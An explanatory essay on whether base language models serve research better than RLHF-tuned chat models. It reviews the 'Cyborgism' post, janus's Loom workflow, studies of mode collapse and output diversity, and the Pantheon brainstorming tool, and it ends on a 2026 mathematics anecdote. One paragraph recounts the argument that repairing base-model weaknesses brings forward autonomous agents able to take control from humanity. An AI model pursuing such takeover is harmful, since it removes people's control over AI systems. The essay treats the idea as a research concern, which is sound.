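# Are base language models better research aids than RLHF-tuned chat models?

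## What "Cyborgism" claimed about base models and chat models

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. Few people have used one. Familiar products such as ChatGPT run on chat models, which developers make by training a base model further until it follows instructions and answers questions in a steady, helpful way. That extra training made language models popular, but since early 2023 people have disputed whether it also made them worse at helping with research. The dispute is mostly about the early stage of research, when someone is looking for ideas and can't yet say what the question is.

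In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The plan, *Our approach to alignment research* (OpenAI, 2022), aimed to train models well enough that researchers could hand them almost all of the field's cognitive labour and spend their own time reviewing the results. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and chat became the usual way to use a language model. *Cyborgism* (NicholasKees and janus, 2023) responded to both developments on 10 February 2023 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. The post proposed that researchers keep directing the work themselves and use base models to extend their own thinking. It argued that the training that produces a good assistant discards much of what makes a language model useful to think with.

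### One prompt, two models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities (this is sampling), adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the steps:

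$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Each sampled token affects all the later ones, so two runs from the same prompt diverge. While writing fiction with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Reynolds and McDonell (2021, *Multiversal views on language models*) observed that this divergence is uneven. At some points the model gives a single token more than 99% of the probability, and forcing a different one produces nonsense. At other points it spreads the probability over several tokens, each of which leads to a different but coherent text. Ten such points, with two equally likely tokens at each, produce 1,024 possible versions of a paragraph.

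A base model's response to a prompt can look odd to anyone used to chat. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts Llama 3.1 405B Base with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida in 2006, John McCain, an executive order about faith-based organisations, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a treaty on plant varieties, and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI trained from the same base model, replies in two sentences that Bush was president and served from January 2001 to January 2009.

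Sometimes the base model doesn't answer at all. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) compares GPT-3 with InstructGPT, a version tuned to follow instructions, on a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 produced four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave a one-sentence explanation. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 continues the line as if it were on some random web page. A page containing such a request may well be a list of exercises, which would explain why GPT-3 added more.

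Post-training is the name for all the training that turns a base model into a tuned model, of which chat models are the commonest kind. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Contractors wrote good answers to customers' prompts, and the company trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output they would prefer. Last, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its outputs scored highly with the reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of his course on the subject, writes the quantity that this last step maximises as

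$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output $y$ on prompt $x$, $\pi$ is the model in training, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model as it stood before this step. The second term is a penalty that grows as the new model's probabilities move away from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets its weight. Nothing in the first term rewards variety. If one kind of answer scores best, the model gains by giving it every time, and only the penalty holds it back. So there was reason to suspect a narrowing before anyone measured it.

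People in 2023 often said "RLHF" when they meant post-training in general. OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models it sold with a slightly different method, later named FeedME, which fine-tunes a model on human demonstrations and on model outputs to which raters gave the top score. Developers have since added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on tasks such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Lambert now treats RLHF as one of several components of post-training.

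OpenAI's raters preferred the outputs of InstructGPT, a tuned model, with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But in the August plan, OpenAI also reported that some customers found InstructGPT "significantly less creative" than the pretrained models, which the company had not noticed from public benchmarks. These findings are compatible because a rater who compares single answers to a specific request doesn't see what else each model would have produced if asked again.

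### Four weaknesses, and what a human can do with them

NicholasKees and janus describe a base model as a simulator that continues any kind of text and has no fixed character or goal. They give four reasons it makes a poor assistant. It lacks goal-directedness, since a correct answer is only one of many ways to continue a document that opens with a question. It loses track of long texts, partly because it can take in only so much text at once, and partly because its own output becomes evidence about what comes next, so one mistake makes others more likely. It is poorly grounded in reality and can't tell today's date, for example, unless the prompt contains it. And it isn't robust, because small accidents of sampling compound until the text resembles nothing in the training data.

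OpenAI was tuning these traits away. NicholasKees and janus would rather keep them and have a person supply what the model lacks. Because a base model's text has no fixed direction, a small change to the prompt will start a new line of thought. The model's short memory lets it start afresh, which is hard for a person who has been stuck on a problem for a week. It is not anchored to the real world or to one character, so it will continue from false or impossible premises and write in almost anyone's voice. By contrast, they note, ChatGPT takes some work to get out of its helpful character.

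Their remaining point is about variance, and I'd be tempted to call it the heart of the matter.

A company with a mass-market product has to care about its model's worst outputs, while a researcher who reads ten continuations and discards nine cares about the best. The post gives no formula for this trade-off, but a made-up example can illustrate it. Suppose output quality follows a bell curve, the tuned model's average is one point higher, and the base model's outputs spread twice as widely (a standard deviation of two points against one). If each model produces one output, the tuned model's is better on average. The expected best of several outputs is above the average by about 0.56 standard deviations for two outputs, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. The base model's best output is therefore about as good as the tuned model's at four outputs, and about half a point better at ten. This assumes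 that the researcher can recognise the best output and has time to read the others. It also assumes that varied outputs differ in quality, when they may differ only in wording.

"Cyborgism" disagrees with OpenAI less than its tone suggests. OpenAI described tuning as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. NicholasKees and janus agree that the abilities come from pretraining, but they think tuning makes a few of them easy to access and many others hard to access.

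### How janus worked

An appendix by janus alone describes the practice behind the theory. janus met GPT-3 in the summer of 2020 through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use the model. The first output was typically far worse than what the model would produce after enough retries, but each retry took fifteen seconds and the game couldn't keep alternative branches. janus eventually built Loom, an interface that generates many continuations of a text, keeps them as a tree, and lets the user choose which branch to extend. socketteer labels the public version, *loom*, experimental. It lets the user generate a chosen number of continuations from a point in the tree, edit them in place, and save the whole tree to a file.

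The name "Loom" came from the game. In one of janus's stories, a character began to talk about a "Loom of Time". When janus branched the story to have another character ask about it, one branch eventually led the model to write an operating manual for such a device. This is a striking case of a base model contributing to a real tool, but it's hard to judge how much the model contributed. Before the manual was written, janus already wanted batches of continuations and a tree to store them in, and janus credits the manual to many rounds of selecting the text closest to what was on janus's mind.

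janus calls the core of the method "manual iterative rejection sampling". Generate a batch of continuations, fewer than five on average but upwards of a hundred in some situations. Pick one, go on for a paragraph at most, and repeat. janus wrote little by hand, often half a sentence or a single word, and steered mostly by selection. The concepts under study went into a story, a comment thread or an instruction manual, which janus then let run forward. The largest tree came to about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch to about 300.

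Nearly all of this work used davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and code-davinci-002, a later base model that OpenAI soon moved to withdraw. janus avoided tuned models for two reasons. They are designed for exchanges between a user and an assistant, which was rarely the text janus wanted, and their continuations are too similar for choosing among them to steer the text much. Choosing one of a hundred distinct, equally likely continuations adds about 6.6 bits of information to the text, while choosing among a hundred near-copies adds almost none.

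In alignment work, janus used the models for:

- exploring framings and new concepts, some of which went into *Simulators*, janus's 2022 post on what kind of thing a base model is;
- generating proposals for using human or AI feedback to align a system, and names for the abstractions in them;
- simulating futures shaped by increasingly powerful generative AI;
- drafting forum posts from outlines;
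- expanding and criticising ideas in dialogue with simulated alignment researchers, and generating imaginary comment sections for drafts.

It became a running joke that janus would answer a collaborator's idea by saying GPT had suggested it weeks or months earlier. This is some evidence that GPT produced ideas a working researcher would take seriously, but it is little evidence about tuned models, since janus did not give one the same problems. Reynolds and McDonell's small trial with a similar tree interface also lacked a comparison model, and its five test users were writing fiction rather than doing research. They wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3, and three reported a creative freedom they had not imagined before.

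### What the authors conceded

janus reports that GPT-3 had "not been massively directly helpful" for alignment research, because the research is hard and the model was still too weak to help much with technical tasks such as formalising ideas. janus also used it intensively for only about six months. The gains janus claims are indirect. Long hours with the model taught janus how language models behave, including the value of having a model reason step by step, which janus wrote about in 2020, two years before it was widely known. Those hours also made oddities easier to spot, such as mode collapse, in which repeated samples give nearly the same answer (the subject of janus's earlier post *Mysteries of mode collapse*), and gave janus practice for working with stronger models later. These are real benefits for someone who studies language models, but a chemist would get much less from them.

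NicholasKees and janus are also cautious in the main text. They call much of their evidence anecdotal, and the first risk they list is that the project might not work well enough to matter. In a footnote, they grant that RLHF has advantages and that tuned models will probably stay useful. They claim only that avoiding such tuning widens what a researcher can do. They also don't object to all further training. janus wanted custom models trained on alignment writing and personal data, and even listed training on human feedback collected during the work as a promising direction.

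Commenters on *Cyborgism* objected to how much human time the method takes. Several cited Amdahl's law, a rule from computing under which handing over a fraction $p$ of a job speeds up the whole job by at most $1/(1-p)$, which is a factor of two for half the work and ten for 90% of it. One of them doubted that the method would raise the rate of research by even 50%. The objection applies strongly to janus's way of working, in which a person has to read and choose at every paragraph. Another reader tried Loom and found it fun but frustrating at times.

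### Usefulness and danger

The post has a second reason for avoiding tuned models, which is easily confused with the first. NicholasKees and janus regard the four weaknesses as the missing pieces of an autonomous agent, a system that pursues goals with little human help. They argue that researchers who repair these weaknesses, even to build a harmless-looking research assistant, bring forward the day when someone builds an agent capable of taking control from humanity. This argument is about what people should develop, and it doesn't depend on whether base models or chat models are better research aids. It also applies less strongly to a researcher who only uses a chat model that a company has already released.

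The claim about usefulness can be tested without settling any of that. It rests on three premises:

1. Tuning narrows what a model will say, so that repeated samples from a tuned model cover less ground than samples from the base model it came from.
2. For open-ended thinking, with a human selecting among the outputs, range is worth more than reliability.
3. The gain is large enough to repay the skill and time that a base model demands.

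## Does training on human feedback narrow what a model says?

Post-training narrows what a model says in nearly every direct comparison between a base model and the tuned models made from it. But human feedback is only one of the causes, and the observations that started the argument came from a model that OpenAI hadn't trained with RLHF.

### Random numbers and wedding parties

In November 2022 janus posted a collection of odd outputs from text-davinci-002, an instruction-following model that OpenAI sold to developers. The clearest examples involved random numbers. When janus asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a small bump at 42. text-davinci-002 put about 10% to 70% on a single number, usually 97, 33 or 42. When prompted about a fair die, it favoured the highest face. But when janus formatted the request as a Python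 session, text-davinci-002 gave a more even spread than davinci did.

The model's prose was repetitive too. To the question "are bugs real?" it tended to reply that there is no one answer. janus changed words in the middle of such replies and let the model continue, and the new text often ended on almost the same sentence as the old. (The example was weaker than it looked. A commenter who reran the question found that only about 36% of replies opened that way, and that about half simply said bugs are real.)

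janus raised the model's temperature to test whether tuning had only lowered it. Temperature is a sampling setting that makes likely tokens likelier when it is below 1 and flattens the probabilities when it is above 1. At 1.4 the output changed little, and at 1.9 it became nonsense before any other sensible answer appeared.

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, told janus about a more extreme case. His team had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. Whatever story opening it received, the model continued it to a wedding party, usually by a plausible route. At least once it broke off the story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. This happened because the reward favoured a single quality and too little constrained the model, which also makes the case poor evidence about models that companies train with more care.

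OpenAI's documentation listed text-davinci-002 as a FeedME model, not an RLHF model. janus later removed "due to RLHF" from the post's title and apologised for helping to spread the mistake. The observations still stood, but their cause was unclear. Jan Leike said that the top-rated outputs in FeedME's training data came from a mix of earlier models, with probably very few from base models. text-davinci-002 might therefore have acquired a narrowness that RLHF had produced in those earlier models, but nobody outside OpenAI could check.

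### Measuring the spread

A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, came from Conjecture, the company where janus had done the original work. It compared models by entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible outputs:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If a model gives each of the 101 integers from 0 to 100 the same probability, the entropy is 6.66 bits. If it gives 97 a probability of 70% and spreads the rest evenly over the other integers, the entropy is about 2.9 bits, the same as for choosing among about seven integers with equal probability.

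The reply tested text-davinci-003, an RLHF model that OpenAI released after janus's post. The model's answers to janus's first prompt didn't collapse to 97. Across four prompts, two from janus and two written as computer sessions, the base model's entropy was not consistently higher than the tuned models'. On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random" between 1 and 100, the base model had the lowest entropy, although text-davinci-002 seemed not to answer that prompt with numbers in the range.

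The first version of this comparison used davinci as the base model, but commenters pointed out that both tuned models descend from code-davinci-002. After rerunning the tests with the right base model, the author reported similar results overall, but no case as stark as the one davinci had produced. The same mistake affected janus's random-number result less, because janus had found that code-davinci-002 and davinci usually gave very similar numbers.

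The reply also gave a reason to expect less collapse from RLHF than from ordinary fine-tuning, which usually lacks RLHF's penalty for moving away from the earlier model. This argument is weaker when the developer sets a weaker penalty.

The best objection came from the writer Gwern, who pointed out in the comments that entropy over the next token can stay high while every output converges on the same content. The wedding-party model might have had many ways to word each sentence, in which case a graph of token entropy wouldn't have distinguished it from other models. Gwern also found text-davinci-003 much harder to steer than text-davinci-002 when asking for poems, and suggested comparing whole samples by meaning, which later researchers mostly did.

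Soon afterwards OpenAI's report on GPT-4 showed that RLHF had damaged the model's calibration, which the reply acknowledged in an added note. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests calibration on the meaning of whole answers. It samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and compares the largest group's share with how often such answers are right. By this measure base models are "remarkably calibrated", although they were trained only to predict the next token. The spread of a base model's answers therefore helps readers judge how much to trust them. A tuned model may express its doubt in words instead, and some of the lost spread is intentional. As one commenter told janus, a model that gives a claim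 an 80% probability should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" in four replies out of five.

### Base and tuned versions side by side

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Meta's Llama 3.1 base model, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, with four tuned versions of it. The GPT-3 dispute had lacked such a comparison between models of known ancestry. West and Potts collected 1,500 integers between 0 and 10 from each model. The base models' choices were not perfectly uniform, but the tuned models' choices deviated from uniformity roughly ten times as much or more. All the models favoured 7, the base models only slightly, which suggests that tuning amplified an existing bias.

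When the models produced ten integers in a row, tuned models looked better, and some with 70 billion parameters used the integers more evenly overall than the base model did. They did this by avoiding repeats. Their sequences most often had no repeats, which would happen only about once in 650 tries if the integers were truly random. The base models most often produced three repeats, as a real random generator does.

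West and Potts also had the models play a hiding game against an opponent who could see their probabilities and searched the most likely spot. The 70B base model escaped 75.5% of the time, while its tuned versions escaped between 31.0% and 53.1% of the time. In a poetry contest judged by people, with four topics and five poems per model, a base-model poem won for originality on every topic, for pleasantness on none, and for overall preference on one. Four topics is very few, but the result fits the reward explanation, since the judges' preferences tracked pleasantness and had almost no relation to originality.

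Newer models still show the bias on simple choices. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested favored option C when the options differed only in their labels.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different answers 20 tuned models gave in ten samples per prompt. Two answers counted as different only if someone who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new names didn't count. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 1.76 different answers out of ten and GPT-4o averaged 2.88. Small models did better, with a one-billion-parameter Llama averaging 6.74. Eight of the researchers also answered the prompts, and their answers varied more than those of most leading models. A trained classifier decided which answers were different and agreed with human labels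 79% of the time, so small gaps between scores mean little.

*NoveltyBench* had no base models, but *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied *NoveltyBench*'s method to the base and tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, using requests from real chat users. The base model gave 8.13 different answers out of ten, and the tuned version gave 2.58. A reward model scored the base model's answers at 1.28 for quality on average and the tuned version's at 7.62. Off-topic answers can also count as different, so the diversity scores should be read together with the quality scores.

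*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the best-known study of sameness, supports the premise less directly. It sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests and turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The average similarity between one model's answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2. Different models also gave similar answers. These figures don't show how much of the similarity came from tuning.

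These similarity results also look more dramatic than they should. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two answers to the same request share a topic and format even when their ideas differ. Of the pairs they judged to express different ideas, 20% to 32% still passed the 0.8 similarity mark. The original paper's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. But people have made that comparison since Heraclitus, and neither team had a usable set of human answers to compare with the models' answers.

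### Which training does it?

In 2023 Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF reduced variety among answers to the same prompt and across different prompts, which made RLHF seem the likely cause of the narrowing. Finding out more exactly where the loss occurs requires saved copies of a model from every stage of its training. The Allen Institute for AI released such copies for its Olmo 3 models, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured the output diversity of 13 of them on 15 tasks.

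The Think and Instruct model lines go through the same three stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then trains it on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the other without a separate reward model. The last stage is RLVR. The Think line learned from long worked solutions written by two other models, and the Instruct line learned from a broader mix. A third line, RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RLVR. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety of meaning.

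| Line | SFT | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of variety in both full lines came from imitation, before any preference training. This fits the account of FeedME fairly well, since FeedME also trained models to imitate selected outputs. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data, because a model that learns to copy the narrow range of answers from two related teachers becomes narrow too. The Instruct line started from the already narrowed Think model and recovered a median of 40% of the lost variety when it trained on more sources.

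Other results suggest different causes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which SFT preserved variety and DPO destroyed it. It also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) reports that three measures of variety fell steadily over 200 steps of RLVR, whereas Karouzos and colleagues saw a slight rise in one line of models. These findings can all be true if the loss of variety depends on what a stage trains on and how much variety is left when it begins, but they rule out the simple claim that RLHF is the cause.

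### Lost mistakes and reworded ideas

A model that stops making mistakes will give less varied answers, but this loss of variety is harmless. To separate it from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues took six tasks with checkable answers and measured variety a second time among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, so most of it was real narrowing. In mathematics, 57% to 64% remained. On two programming tests, the figures were 38% and less than 10%, so much of the apparent narrowing in code came from the model writing fewer wrong programs.

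No such check exists for a story or a research idea. In creative writing, the effective number of different stories among 16 samples fell from 6.9 for the base model to about 2.6 for both the Think and Instruct models. A judge model chose the tuned models' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of the base model's variety, but its stories were no better.

A model's wording can become more varied even as its ideas become more alike. On the same writing task, the Think model's score for varied word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A researcher who skims ten such outputs may take a while to notice that they all make the same suggestion, because each is worded differently. This also supports Gwern's objection to token entropy.

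### Deleted, or only made unlikely?

The RLHF objective given earlier implies that a model can bury an answer without losing it. With the reward $r$, the penalty weight $\beta$ and the earlier model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the probabilities that maximise the objective are

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

which is never zero for an answer that the earlier model could give. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, add that raters favour familiar text. Suppose the reward is an answer's quality plus $\alpha \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)$, a bonus for being typical. Then among equally good answers

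$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If the base model gives four equally good answers probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and $\alpha/\beta$ is 4, training changes these to about 79%, 19%, 2.5% and 0.08%. The last answer is still possible, but someone who draws ten samples will almost never see it.

*Verbalized Sampling* tries to get such answers back by asking the model for a set of responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. According to VentureBeat, the research team thinks the rating bias suppresses what the model knows rather than erasing it. The exact wording of the prompt may not matter much. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt did about as well as a plain counterpart when GPT-4o could list up to 50 answers (68.6% coverage against 68.1%), and the benchmark's own request for all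 the answers reached 89.8%. A fairer comparison of a base model with a chat model would therefore let the chat model write a list, because drawing ten separate samples, as janus did with a base model, can understate the range of answers a chat model can give.

But prompting has limits. Schaeffer and colleagues reworded a prompt five ways to ask for creative or unexpected metaphors, and all five raised variety as measured by embeddings. But the effective number of distinct ideas was 3.34 with the original prompt and at most 3.99 with the reworded ones, a difference they couldn't distinguish from chance. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) states another limit. One of the paper's test prompts tells the model that it chose the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs and asks it to correct this.

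Karouzos and colleagues go further and conclude that changes at the sampling stage alone can't fix the collapse, but their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim. They found that variety didn't return when they stopped the Think models from writing out their reasoning, but they didn't test requests for lists or for different answers. The evidence so far suggests that users can recover much of what they know how to ask for. This is less helpful to someone who can't yet describe what they're looking for, which is the situation "Cyborgism" addresses.

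The most successful method for recovering variety uses the base model. Wang and colleagues' system, BACo, runs a base model and its tuned version together and chooses between them at each word. In the best version, the tuned model handles punctuation and formatting, and the base model takes over where it assigns no token a high probability, since several continuations are plausible there. Overall, the method improved the combination of variety and quality by 21.3% over the strongest alternative. Four expert raters judged its sets of answers more varied than the tuned model's on 79% of *NoveltyBench* prompts, and rated their quality higher, at 4.04 against 2.83 out of five. Pairing two tuned models the same way produced almost no gain, so the base model evidently contributed something that a second tuned model couldn't. However, the tests used small models, and the method requires access to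 both versions.

### Many attempts at one problem

If tuning mostly shifts probability among answers the base model can already produce, the base model should catch up given enough attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability $1-(1-p)^k$. Suppose a tuned model always solves the same 60% of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. On one attempt, the tuned model solves 60% of the problems and the base model solves 5% on average. After 100 attempts, the base model would be expected to have solved over 99% of them.

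Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RLVR models did better than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given many. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on a set of school mathematics problems. The base model got 56% right on a single attempt and the Think model 93%, but with 16 attempts every model solved between 94% and 97%. They read this as a difference in reliability rather than ability. School problems are too easy to show whether the same is true of hard ones.

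Defenders of RLVR have two good answers. On problems with short numerical answers, a model that guesses hundreds of times will sometimes be right by luck, so a success after many attempts doesn't necessarily show that it could reason its way to the answer. And a limit found in the training runs of 2025 may not apply to longer or better ones. Training that keeps more variety might also avoid the trade-off. *PRISM* (2026) describes a method that lets a developer get varied samples on demand, and reports that this variety persists after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code.

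Even if Yue and colleagues are right, the base model's advantage depends on being able to find the good attempt. In mathematics, a program can check a hundred answers in moments, but a person looking for a research idea has to read all hundred attempts.

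## Does a wider range of outputs help a person do research?

How much range is worth depends on how many outputs someone will read. Take a second invented example, less kind to the base model than the earlier one. Draft quality follows a bell curve. The base model's drafts average 4 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the tuned model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of the best of $n$ drafts is

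$$\mu + \sigma m_n$$

where $\mu$ is a model's average, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $m_n$ is the expected largest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.16 for five draws, 2.51 for a hundred).

| Drafts read | Base model | Tuned model | Tuned model, if its average were 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
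| 400 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

The base model overtakes the tuned one at just under 30 drafts. In the earlier example, where the gap was one point, four drafts were enough. If the tuned model's average rises to 7, the base model needs more than 400. Because $m_n$ grows so slowly, each extra point in the tuned model's average adds far more drafts for a person to read than the previous point did.

The crossing point doesn't account for reading time. Someone who would have read five of the tuned model's drafts has to read about eleven of the base model's to do as well. At two minutes each, thirty drafts take an hour to read.

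The table also assumes a perfect judge. If the reader's scores contain random errors with standard deviation $\tau$, the draft that the reader picks has an expected true quality of

$$\mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\, m_n$$

Small errors do little harm, and at $\tau = 1$ they slightly favour the base model, because its drafts are further apart and so easier to rank. But at $\tau = 3$ the crossing moves to just over 100 drafts, and the chosen draft is worth about 6.8 points, less than a point above the tuned model's average first draft. Errors that large are realistic for research ideas, which can take months to prove good or bad. Errors are probably larger for base-model text, since a good idea in a rambling draft is easy to miss.

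Nobody has measured these averages for research ideas. The reward-model scores for the two versions of Llama 3 8B suggest a wide gap, but reward models measure roughly what tuning optimizes for.

NicholasKees and janus would say that this arithmetic measures the wrong thing. In *Cyborgism*, they suggest using a language model to inject variance into human thought. A conversation with another researcher can help even when you disagree with everything they say, because an unfamiliar remark prompts a connection you needed. On this view, a bad draft wastes only the time it takes to read, and a second copy of a good draft adds nothing. That seems right about conversations. It also implies that people who work with a base model should have more varied ideas of their own, which could be tested.

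### An experiment with essay writers

The closest controlled test with people used opinion essays. Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, hired 38 writers with professional writing or copyediting experience. In each session, a writer wrote three essays of about 300 words on different topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. They wrote one alone, one with the base model davinci, and one with text-davinci-003, the RLHF model from the entropy comparison. When using a model, the writer could press a key to see five continuations, then accept one, edit it, or ignore them all. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten for each combination of topic and condition.

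Writers accepted a suggestion after 71.32% of their requests to the base model and 70.49% of those to the tuned one. Each model supplied about a third of the text written with it. With five options on screen, the base model's suggestions were as usable as the tuned model's, at least for short continuations that a writer can judge at a glance.

To compare the essays' content, Padmakumar and He had another model reduce each one to a list of key points, about seven per essay. They then scored how much the wording of lists on the same topic overlapped, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.1536 for essays written alone, 0.1578 with the base model and 0.1660 with the tuned model. Only the tuned model's essays differed significantly from the others. The share of distinct key points fell in the same order. Under one setting for grouping similar points, it was 94.1% for essays written alone, 92.7%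 with the base model and 87.7% with the tuned model.

So the tuned model made different people's essays more alike, as the first premise implies. Essays written with the base model were slightly less varied on these measures than essays written with no help, though the differences could be due to chance. Padmakumar and He also found that working with a model didn't affect the text the writers typed themselves, so if davinci's suggestions prompted unusual thoughts, the writers didn't put them in their own text.

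However, the writers had little reason to look for unusual ideas. They spent about 15 minutes on each essay, on topics where the obvious points are good enough, and nobody asked them to solve a problem. The effect was small, and the experiment measured how similar different writers' essays were, whereas a researcher working alone cares about the range of their own ideas. The two models, both now very old, also have the ancestry problem that spoiled the first entropy test, so they may have differed in more than their tuning. The experiment did not measure whether either model's suggestions would be useful in research.

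### Pantheon

NicholasKees later helped build a brainstorming tool in which the AI prompts the human. The 2024 announcement, *Pantheon Interface*, presents the tool as part of the cyborgism project and as the opposite of most AI apps. The user types thoughts one at a time, as in a diary. AI characters called daemons read along and add comments and questions, which are supposed to lead the user to thoughts they wouldn't have had alone.

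The team meant to run the daemons on base models and spent a lot of time writing prompts that gave them useful personalities. Some of these prompts worked fairly well until a user typed something. The user's notes looked nothing like the text that had established the character, and the daemons, the team wrote, "would always collapse into chaotic nonsense". The team also found it hard to think of a kind of document in which such a character would plausibly reply to someone's notes.

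The released version uses chat models to run the daemons and a base model only to predict the user's next thought. The team calls these predictions "sometimes interesting" but far from the best use of a base model.

This is an anecdote about one design, but the people reporting it wanted base models to work. It also bears on the third premise, that the gain is worth the effort. The team describes Loom as an interface that leaves most of the adapting to the user. Its users learn what kinds of text the model continues well and try not to disturb it. Pantheon required the model to adapt instead, so that the user could think about the problem, but the base model couldn't do it. janus got results with base models after spending hours a day learning to supply what the model needed.

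Left alone, the chat-model daemons got stuck on the same canned responses, as "Cyborgism" had predicted. The team had each daemon write a long list of possible replies and then narrow it down, favoring surprising ones. One user who read the intermediate lists thought many of the discarded questions were better than the ones the daemons chose. A member of the team agreed that good questions were being lost and called surprise a crude way to choose. In this case, the chat model produced enough range when asked for a list, but good questions were lost when the list was narrowed.

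In the announcement, the team proposes hybrid daemons, in which a chat model and a base model each write part of the reasoning, so that the base model can "inject creativity" into the chat model. The team had tried this only a little. Wang and colleagues have since shown that a mixture can work, at least with small models. Their system, BACo, switches between a base model and a tuned model word by word.

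How the two models should divide the work is less obvious. A commenter on the essay *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)* recommended the paper *NUDGING*, in which the base model writes the answer and a tuned model takes over wherever the base model is least certain. According to the commenter, replacing fewer than 10% of the tokens was enough to match a tuned model on benchmarks, and most of the replacements were transitional phrases. BACo does the reverse and gives the uncertain points to the base model. Both rules make sense for their purposes, because the uncertain points are where a base model's variety comes from and also where it goes off topic.

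### What tuned models did in 2026

People working with tuned models have solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* notes that Alpöge found it with Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released to the public a few weeks earlier.

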